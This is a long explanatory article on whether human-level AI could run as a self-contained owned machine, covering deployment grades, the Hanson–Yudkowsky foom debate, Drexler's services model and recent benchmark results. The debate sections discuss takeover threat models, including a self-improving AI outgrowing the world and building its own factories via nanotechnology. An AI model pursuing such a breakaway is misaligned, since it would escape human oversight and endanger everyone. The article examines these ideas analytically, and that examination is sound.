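# Could a "brain in a box" be built? General human-level AI as a standalone product

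## What is a "brain in a box"?

A "brain in a box" is a single artificial intelligence (AI) system that can reason roughly as broadly and as well as a person, and that its owner can use without the servers of the company that made it. Most people who use a capable AI today rent access over the internet to a model that runs in a large company's data centre. They would own a brain in a box the way they own a drill or a car.

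A brain in a box could be a shoebox-sized machine on a desk in a small engineering firm, with no network connection. For a month it is given the office manager's work. In the first week it checks a supplier's contract against the purchase orders and finds two prices that don't match. It also builds a cash-flow forecast, fixes a fault in the stock-keeping program and drafts a reply to a customer who wants a refund. In the third week it receives a new 200-page export rule on a memory stick, and has to learn the rule and work out which orders are affected. On the last day the supplier's contract comes up again, and the machine has to remember what it settled three weeks earlier.

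The machine is a brain in a box if it does the month's work about as well as a capable adult would with the same documents and no network. Pulling the cable tests whether the reasoning happens on the machine itself. In normal use, the owner would probably leave it online for email and web searches.

General human-level reasoning, in this sense, is the ability to solve new problems in most intellectual fields about as well as a capable adult, including learning whatever the problems require. That is a lower bar than many people set for "artificial general intelligence". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, defines that term in its glossary as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A brain in a box could be poor at many things, as most professionals are. It also needs no body, so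 it doesn't have to be able to do physical work such as housework or plumbing.

The phrase comes from arguments about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, spoke of "a brain in a box in a basement" in a June 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In the transcript, printed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he says he stole the words from an unnamed "someone else". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, revived the phrase in June 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he guesses that the box could be a single gaming graphics card. Both men meant a prototype that soon overtakes the rest of the world, which is a much stronger idea than a product for sale. The image of a small team in a basement is left over from that stronger idea.

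### What would be inside

Most of today's general AI systems are built around a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation, that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. It reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To write a reply, the model takes in all the tokens so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A page takes several hundred of these rounds, and a hard problem can take many thousands, because current models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

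The calculation depends on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the billions of numbers that make up the model. The developer sets them by training the network on enormous quantities of text. Each time the network predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference.

Much of the case for a brain in a box depends on the fact that training a model takes far more hardware than running it (inference). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a file, and anyone who has that file and a computer with enough memory to hold it can run the model, though perhaps slowly. At one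 byte per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes.

Some developers publish that file, which makes the model open-weight. They usually keep back the training data and code, so calling the model "open source" overstates what they have released. A person who downloads an open-weight model can run, study and modify it, but could not recreate it from scratch.

A model alone only continues text. To do the office manager's job, it has to open files, run programs and keep track of what it has finished. An agent is a model that acts in steps toward a goal, and the harness is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, lists what the newest harnesses handle: orchestration, scheduling, context, calls to tools and "a kind of persistence". A harness can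 be small enough to fit on any phone. Karpathy puts the core of NanoClaw, one of the newest, at about 4,000 lines of code. The month-long test still depends heavily on the harness, because the parameters of an ordinary LLM stay fixed while it works. Anything the machine learns about the export rule in the third week has to be kept as text, either in the tokens the model is reading or in notes that the harness saves and shows to it again.

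### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who predicts a brain in a box may be making any of three claims:

- **One general system.** General ability comes in a single system, which can take on the contract, the forecast and the faulty program alike.
- **One self-contained machine.** The system fits in a machine that a person or a small firm can own.
- **One small project.** A handful of people with modest means could create it.

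Each can be true while the others are false. General ability might arrive in one system that can run only in a data centre, because the finished model needs racks of chips to answer a single question. Customers would then subscribe to human-level AI from one of a few very large companies instead of running it on their own hardware.

"One system" can also include several models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a combination of models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other software. Its users reasonably treat it as one thing. A sensible test is whether the owner can hand over a job without knowing which component will do it. A set of specialist programs that a person has to choose among would fail this test, however good each one was.

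Narrow AI systems have long been self-contained. A chess program on a phone can beat the best human players without a network connection, but it cannot read a contract. A self-contained system also doesn't have to come from a small developer. In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone may download and run. The user's machine can be modest because a large company has already paid for the training. The most obvious way to build a brain in a box is also through a huge project whose product happens to fit on a desk.

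A small project might also succeed without producing a box. A few researchers could discover a much better learning algorithm and still have to rent a data centre to run the resulting system. More often, it is unclear whether a small group can be said to have "created" the system. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models (trained existing models a little further) on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. A small group can afford that, but someone else has already trained the student, and the teacher may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The group's success would therefore not show that it could have built the system alone.

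The claims also need different evidence. Tests of ability help show whether one system can be general. Whether it fits in one machine depends on the size of the finished model and on the memory and speed of computers that people can buy, but these don't establish who could have trained it. Whether a small project could build it depends on what training costs and how much of the necessary knowledge is still undiscovered.

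### Four grades of standalone

In a standalone system, the user has the model, computer and memory, and all three work without the provider. Real arrangements fall short of this to different degrees. Most fit into one of four grades, which can be told apart by asking three practical questions.

| Grade | Who holds the weights? | Who can switch it off? | What works offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The provider | The provider, for one customer or for everyone | Nothing that needs the model |
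| Downloadable weights on rented servers | The user, on a cloud company's disks | The cloud company, though the user can take the file elsewhere | Nothing on the user's desk |
| One workstation or small server | The owner | The owner, or someone who can reach the machine | Reasoning, local files and local tools |
| Consumer computer or phone | The owner | The owner, or someone who can reach the machine | The same, with a smaller model |

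The provider of a hosted AI service can change the terms on which its customers use it. In the spring of 2026, many people were running OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents, on flat-rate subscriptions to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Going Local* (Brodsky, 2026) quotes the email that ended this, which said that from noon on April 4 outside harnesses would "no longer draw from your Claude subscription usage limits". Anthropic did not ban anyone, and customers could still pay for each use. But the email gave about a day's notice of a change that affected thousands of assistants, and the people who had set them up could only pay more or leave.

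Hugging Face (2026), which distributes open models and sells access to hosted ones, offered those users two alternatives in *Liberate your OpenClaw*, matching the next grades in the table. They could use an open model on someone else's servers, the fastest way back to a capable agent, or run one entirely on their own hardware for privacy and control.

An open model running on rented servers passes the test of doing without its maker's servers. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the copy would go on working even if the maker went bankrupt or changed its mind. If the cloud company closes the account, the user can load the same file onto a competitor's machines. The arrangement still fails the test of being self-contained, because the user needs a network connection to reach the model, and the cloud company, or a government that gives it orders, can stop the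 work for a while.

The workstation is the first true example of the box. In August 2026 Apple announced a Mac Studio desktop with its M5 Ultra chip. It costs $5,499 with 96 gigabytes of memory and far more with the maximum of 512, according to *What to watch for as Apple rolls out new Macs* (Nusca, 2026), which estimates that a Mac Studio with every option costs as much as a small new car. The cheaper Mac mini starts at $899 with 16 gigabytes and can have at most 32. An owner has the same control over either machine, but the largest Mac Studio can hold much larger models. Even at one byte per parameter, the 100-billion-parameter example above does not fit in 32 gigabytes, while 512 gigabytes can hold it several times over.

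Publishing the weights is the usual way to reach these grades, but a company could also sell a sealed machine with the parameters encrypted inside. The owner could use it without an internet connection but could not copy or alter the model. If the machine had to check a licence over the internet every month, the maker would regain the power to shut it off, and the machine would be closer to a hosted service than it looked. Conversely, many people use open-weight models through a website, and for them the openness changes little from day to day except that they could use the same model elsewhere.

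An AI agent can look like a brain in a box when its model actually runs elsewhere. *Claude AI agents are driving record Mac mini demand* (The Next Web, 2026) describes Tyler Cadwell, who sells engraved glassware in Arizona and drives into the canyons with a battery-powered Mac mini in the passenger seat of his Ford Bronco. As he drives, he talks to an agent he calls Etchie, which writes code, answers customers and manages his stock. The Mac mini runs only the harness, OpenClaw, and connects over a Starlink satellite link to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which do the reasoning in distant data centres. Without that link, Cadwell would still have his files and tools, but no model to run the agent.

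This makes sales of small computers a poor measure of how many people own their AI. In May 2026 Apple raised the Mac mini's starting price to $799 after demand from AI users had depleted supply (Welch and Gurman, 2026, *Apple raises Mac Mini's starting price to $799*). A shortage of memory chips was also limiting supply. Some of the AI users buying Mac minis were running open models at home, while others, like Cadwell, wanted an always-on host for a model they rented. Buyers could also switch from one use to the other within a day. A writer at The Fountain Institute planned to keep everything on the machine but found the local models about half as fast as predicted and "basically unusable" (*I Bought a Mac Mini to Try OpenClaw*, 2026). After hours of adjustments that never explained the slowness, the writer switched to Haiku, a cheaper hosted version of Claude.

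## Will general ability come in one system or in many?

A brain in a box is possible only if one system can be good at most kinds of intellectual work. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how such a system could come about, in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 and in person at Jane Street, a trading firm, in 2011. Both expected machines to do most of the world's mental work eventually, and thought the economy could then grow far faster than it does now. They disagreed about whether one project could pull so far ahead that it outgrew everyone else combined, a process usually called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this likely, while Hanson gave it a small chance and was glad that somebody was working on it.

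### Architecture or content

Much of the argument depended on Hanson's distinction between a system's architecture, which is its most important and least modular features, and its content, which is the small, modular features it accumulates. In a mind, he counted as content facts such as the capital of France, along with routines, strategies and any learned sense of what deserves attention.

Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered most, and his main evidence was the chimpanzee. The human and chimpanzee lines split about five million years ago, which he considered too short a time for evolution to build much complicated new machinery, and the two species have nearly the same brain areas. Yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science. They know things that most people don't, such as how to fish ants out of a nest with a stick, but this content doesn't help them. He concluded that a modest change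 in design can produce an enormous difference in ability.

He then guessed that the AI of 2011 was about ten discoveries short of crossing that gap, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's insight into causality. Later in the same debate, he suggested that one or two might be enough. He thought a team with these discoveries could build a program that understood what it read on the internet and could rewrite its own code.

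Hanson thought humans had pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they learned, so each generation started out knowing more. He compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because many people there do many specific things. A planner could design a better city in the desert, with the subways in the right places, but few people would move there.

Hanson's best historical case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use each tool to build better tools, and he understood what computers could do years before almost everyone else. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders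 and users. But people still had to do the thinking when they used Engelbart's tools, so his failure is weaker evidence about a machine that can do its own research.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed widely about how big a lead would be decisive. Hanson imagined twenty insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰), or six factors of ten. He thought this was nowhere near enough, because he estimated that taking over the world would require growth of more than twenty factors of ten. Yudkowsky thought two to six factors of ten would be enough for a self-improving AI to reach molecular nanotechnology, and that it could then build its own factories.

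Whether a lead widens depends on the shape of growth. If two projects both double their ability every year and one is a year ahead, it stays exactly twice as capable. The result is different when ability speeds up its own improvement. Yudkowsky sketched a simple model of researchers who run as software on the computers they design. If *y* is the logarithm of their speed and *t* is time, then

*dy/dt* = *e*^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

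Their speed is therefore 1/(*C* − *t*), which rises without limit as the date *C* approaches. Suppose *C* falls at the end of month 12 for one project and at the end of month 13 for its rival. The leader is 17 per cent faster after six months, twice as fast after eleven months, and eleven times as fast three days before the end of month 12.

Yudkowsky wrote the model for a whole civilisation of such researchers, and did not expect the curve to continue to infinity. Hanson objected that anyone can produce runaway growth in a model by choosing two factors that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies dozens of factors interact, and with rare exceptions the economy as a whole has grown at a steady exponential rate.

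A lead would also shrink if projects could borrow from one another. In 2008 AI researchers were using many incompatible designs, and Yudkowsky thought this would keep systems from sharing knowledge. Two programs that had each learned what an apple is, for example, would store the idea in incompatible forms. Hanson expected AI to develop as earlier technologies had, with a standard design replacing the many early ones and groups that share their work rarely losing to loners who start from scratch.

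### General ability as a set of services

The rival projects in this debate were still trying to build minds. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started instead from how people produce AI systems and what they use them for. Earlier writers had mostly pictured a very capable AI as a rational agent pursuing goals, an idealised model of a human decision maker.

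His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), set out the reasoning. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece. As they do, the technology helps to improve itself, and the range of services grows until it covers practically everything people want done. Yudkowsky's scenario also includes self-improvement, but within one program rather than across the tools of an industry.

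On this account, generality is the ability to produce new services. When the export rule reaches the office in the third week, a general agent would read it and work out which orders it affects. With services, one program might turn the rule into a specification, and others might build and test a checker for it. The office would then run the checker, which could do only that task. Drexler called this arrangement "comprehensive AI services" and said that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

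*Comprehensive AI services*, a short reference entry, quotes Drexler's view that agents are one class of product among others, rather than "a natural or necessary engine of progress". The existence of agents therefore doesn't refute him, but it would count against his view if asking a general agent turned out to be the cheapest way to get a new service.

Under his model, a standalone product loaded only with finished services would fail at the first job nobody had foreseen. To get through the month, it would also need the services that develop other services, and those might take up far more room than the checker they produced.

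### The case for a single agent

Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, acknowledged that bounded services could be safer and easier to control than a general agent, although people could still misuse them. The main replies to Drexler are about what customers would buy.

A person who uses separate services, such as a contract reader, a forecasting tool and a letter writer, must decide which to use, carry results from one to the next and notice when something has gone wrong. This is a large part of an office manager's job, and a firm that has the tools must still pay someone to do it. The tools are therefore worth more with an agent that does this work. The agent adds the most value on open-ended assignments, such as running a small business at a profit with little supervision, because the owner can't list the necessary services in advance.

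Another reply is that hard jobs don't divide neatly. Yudkowsky made this argument well before Drexler's report, in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an online essay that scores both men's predictions. He wrote that a machine would have to form new hypotheses, plan over long periods and handle very abstract ideas to do biology research as well as a person, and that a machine with these abilities could learn many other jobs. He compared human-level performance in only one such field to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

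A program can also join narrow services into an agent by making a plan, calling one service after another, checking the results and keeping notes. Today's harnesses do roughly this. The limits on each service then no longer limit the whole system, and much of the safety that Alexander described depends on who joins the services. Drexler could accept such a product, since he expected people to build agents, among other things. The remaining dispute is about how the services acquire their abilities and how long the assembled system runs before a person looks at it.

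### How the predictions have turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Hanson did somewhat better overall. It was written when GPT-4 was a leading model, and some of its evidence is now out of date, especially the remark that AI systems could not yet plan far ahead. Most of the outcomes below have become clearer since then.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
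| Can AI projects easily share what they learn? | No, their designs differ too much | Yes, designs will converge | They share a great deal |
| Is a hand-built store of facts a promising route to general AI? | No | Yes | No |
| Which comes first, AI or software copies of scanned human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | AI |
| Does progress come from a few deep insights or many small ones? | A few | Many | Mostly many, along with far more computing |
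| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Much less, with the right architecture | Yes, a great deal of it | Language models do; some game-playing programs don't |

Hanson was most clearly right about sharing between AI systems, which has proved much easier than Yudkowsky feared. Most developers settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text. Developers can also adapt a language model to take in pictures, or combine two image generators that started from the same model by averaging their parameters.

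Hanson's worst prediction bears more directly on whether one system can be general. He had high hopes for Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, and expected machines to use that database well before they could use ordinary human writing. He also called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. But large language models learned from ordinary writing, using a fairly simple architecture, and a single model can now translate a letter, check a contract and repair a program, jobs that once required separate software. This is strong evidence that a single system can be general, and it also counts against a future made up mainly of narrow services.

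It is less clear that Yudkowsky foresaw it. He has since said that Hanson's view left no room for a model like GPT-3, and that he had argued for broad ability from simpler designs. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports finding no plain statement of that argument in the record of the debate. Yudkowsky did predict that human-level AI would work across many fields, but this doesn't show that he expected its design to be simple.

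His claim is stronger for AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level in 2017 without studying any human games. But Go has complete rules, and a program can play itself millions of times with a clear winner each time. The makers of a later program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information, first trained it on records of human play. Export law is even less like Go, and a model learns about it mainly from what people have written. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 language model listed 18 contributors for data, more than for architecture.

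Each man was therefore partly right. In 2011 Hanson said that a box left alone in a basement would stay far behind humanity unless it could inherit what people already had. Training on human writing turned out to be a way to do that. Content matters about as much as Hanson thought, but a single architecture can absorb an enormous amount of it, and the resulting system is a file that anyone who has it can copy. On this evidence, neither man's theory rules out a general system that an owner could keep on a desk.

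### Many parts and many makers

Drexler's picture fits the products better than it fits the models inside them. ChatGPT already combines models with web access, and developers now also add programs that run code and teams of agents that divide up a job. The same model can score differently on a test depending on its harness, the software that surrounds it and connects it to tools.

The parts differ somewhat from the services he had in mind. In a typical team of agents, one may read a contract while another checks the arithmetic, but both are often copies of the same general model, given different instructions for the length of the job. Developers still build separate systems for some narrow tasks, such as playing chess, where a small program does better than a large general one. For most office work, they start with a general model and narrow it, which is nearly the reverse of assembling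 general ability from narrow parts.

The market looks more as Hanson expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell general models of broadly similar ability. Tyler Cadwell's agent in Arizona uses models from two of them. In the 2011 debate, Hanson gave a reason to expect competitors to stay close in ability. He said software companies in Silicon Valley accept that departing employees will leak their secrets because they gain from their neighbours' leaks in return. Yudkowsky replied that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish.

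A close race today doesn't settle who was right about foom. Yudkowsky expects an AI to break away once it can improve itself strongly without much outside help, and several companies could be level until one of them reaches that point. He has not softened his view of what follows. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement Yudkowsky co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that systems with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to AI far beyond any human. That could happen at one company or at several in quick succession. *Foom & Doom 1* adds that a new kind of algorithm, unlike today's language models, could bring a sudden jump.

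Hanson has also restated his position. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a writer in Yudkowsky's camp, quotes a recap in which Hanson expects, if past trends continue, a transition some time in the next few centuries that lasts roughly a decade. Afterwards the world economy might double every few months or faster, instead of about every fifteen years. He expects the change to happen across the whole economy because individual innovations are usually too small to move it very far.

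Hanson also still argues that the spread of innovations matters more for growth than their invention, which makes it hard for one small part of the world to outgrow the rest for long. His critics make the good point that once a single AI does the work of millions of researchers, a discovery made in one part of it could reach all the others in less than a second, without trade or publication. Hanson's historical pattern comes from economies in which ideas had to pass between separate people and firms. It is a reasonable guide while AI companies depend on one another's papers, chips, staff and customers, as they do now, but a much weaker one for a project that no longer needs them.

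*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the new leading defender of gradual change, in part because Hanson had expected copies of human brains to come first. The essay treats Hanson's version as less relevant than it was in 2008. But Hanson's economic argument against a runaway leader doesn't depend on brain copies, and it has held up better than his prediction about them.

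### What "one system" means for a buyer

A company could sell general ability as one model with a thin harness around it. It could also sell a package containing a large model for difficult reasoning, a small one for routine messages, a speech recogniser, a search index and a program for checking arithmetic. The owner of the shoebox in the engineering firm would have little reason to care which it was. Either counts as one system, as long as the parts of a package pass work to each other reliably enough that nobody has to supervise the handoffs.

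A package of several systems is easier to get wrong than a single model. Every part has to be inside the machine, and if one relied on an outside translation service, the work would stop when the machine was disconnected from the internet. Web search would stop with either design, so the seller would have to include reference material or accept that the system has less information offline. The parts also have to fit in memory together, unless the software loads them in turn, which makes the owner wait. A single model avoids some of these problems, but it uses the same large network for a one-line reply as for a cash-flow forecast.

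The seller could also be tempted to send the owner a new module whenever an unfamiliar kind of job came up. With enough modules, the machine might look general for months at a time. But when the export rule arrived on its memory stick, the office would have to wait for the seller's developers to write a checker, so the developers would be doing the general reasoning instead of the machine.

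## How close are today's best systems to general human-level reasoning?

Some people in the AI industry think artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived in hosted form. After OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

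Researchers have proposed many tests for human-level AI but have never agreed on one that would be decisive. Alan Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The Wozniak coffee test checks whether it can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, and the Nilsson employment test checks whether it can do the jobs people do for pay. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another, and the coffee test requires a body, which a brain in a box doesn't need.

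The AGI Society therefore compared Astra's published results with a range of proposed tests. It found evidence for several likely ingredients of general intelligence and no direct results for others. It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the two men's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had written the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check.

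### Learning an unfamiliar game

Of the tests with recent results, ARC-AGI-3 is most like the third week in the engineering office, when a rule arrives that the machine has never seen. It consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A player tries an action, sees what changes on a grid, and has to work out what the objects do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games require only very basic knowledge, so training on internet text helps a model little.

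The score depends on both whether a player wins and how efficiently it learns. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, and a system that needs many more actions scores lower. People can solve every game, but in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

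In the spring of 2026, leading models could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a different one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

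With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. When it had to choose what to write down, it invented a terse algebra as it played to record where each object was and the required order of moves. In another set-up, which let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and then wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened.

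ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is AGI. In ARC Prize's games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite goal. An export rule, by contrast, has exceptions that officials interpret, and two people in the office may want different things from it.

### Where does the system end?

The jump from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent came from changing the harness, the software around the model. With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long, a step called compaction.

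OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness gave the model its recent moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports a larger gain for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent.

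The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, sums up the case for discounting the higher score. ARC Prize reports both scores, but it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also tests every company's model under the same conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains its models with the two settings on and uses those settings in its products.

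The higher score is more relevant to someone buying a box, because the harness would be included with the model and neither setting gives the model any information about a particular game. A harness with hints about the games would be different, because the people who wrote the hints would have done part of the reasoning.

But the lower score matters for a job that lasts a month. No harness can keep a month of reasoning in the model's context word for word, so either the model or the harness has to choose what to save. When Astra had to choose alone, its score fell by more than a third. Compaction worked far better, but it only had to preserve what mattered for one game. In the office, a detail that seems trivial in the first week may decide a dispute three weeks later.

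### Ten abilities, scored separately

A single test can't show where a system is weak. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. A score of 100 would mean that a system matches a well-educated adult in all ten, which is close to the standard for a brain in a box. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

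| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts, science, culture, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and using information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lastingly from experience | 0 | 0 |
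| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing sound | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are more than a year old, and Astra would very likely do better on unfamiliar problems, given its results on the games. Better reasoning alone would not raise the score of zero for storing long-term memories, because the model's parameters are still fixed while it works.

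The total can also mislead. According to the paper itself, a system could score 90 with no long-term memory at all, a form of amnesia that would spoil much of its other work. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. An office manager needs to remember agreements far more than to recognise a tune, but the abilities behind those two skills can add the same number of points.

### How long a task can a model finish?

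METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to relate to a job. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

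*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. Suppose *h* is 40 hours and *β* is 1. The model would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on ten-hour tasks, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

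The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. The office manager's month is mostly a series of jobs that each take between an hour and a few days, so a one-week horizon might cover the longest of them.

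Some models have now reached about that length, at least on METR's kind of task. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

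These figures are much less precise than they sound. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that few people have time to take a test that lasts for days. For the January version of the test, METR (2026) measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Most human times in the November version are also estimates.

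The same proportional increase in task length can also require very different gains in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

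Other scales have a similar weakness. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since late 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale works like a thermometer, on which each degree marks the same increase in temperature. Such scores can rank models, but can't show what fraction of the distance to human-level reasoning is left.

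### Exam scores and real work

Hosted systems do best on hard questions with definite answers. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems. With the help of tools, it scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert questions from many fields. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that a newer model scored 74.2 per cent on the same exam. Most adults could answer only a small share of either test, so these systems are far above human level in some respects.

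Scores are lower on tests that resemble everyday work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business processes. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement, nonetheless credits the model with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" on demanding professional work. On FrontierCode 2.0, which counts a code change as good only if the program's maintainers would accept it, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

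Without human results on the same tasks, some of which many people would fail, the size of the gap between Astra and an office worker is unknown. Astra's score of 41.4 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it is 41.4 per cent as good as an office worker. The low scores do show that a firm could not yet hand over this kind of work without checking it.

OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of the research tasks that staff delegate to them and that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The best models have about the same success rate on METR's tasks that would take a person a week, which is more than ten times as long.

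The gap looks wider still when agents have to succeed more often. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated how long a real task can be for an agent to succeed 80 per cent of the time. The limit was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, 41 and 33 times shorter than estimates based on METR's tests. The METR-based estimates are extrapolated from Epoch AI's index, which may not be the best basis for them, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Correcting for these problems could shrink the gap, but to close it the corrections would have to account for a factor of more than 30.

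The gap most likely comes from how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in those two fields and may not extend to work that is harder to check. For example, no program can check whether a reply to an angry customer was wise, and staff may not find out for months.

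### Two bars that few people could clear

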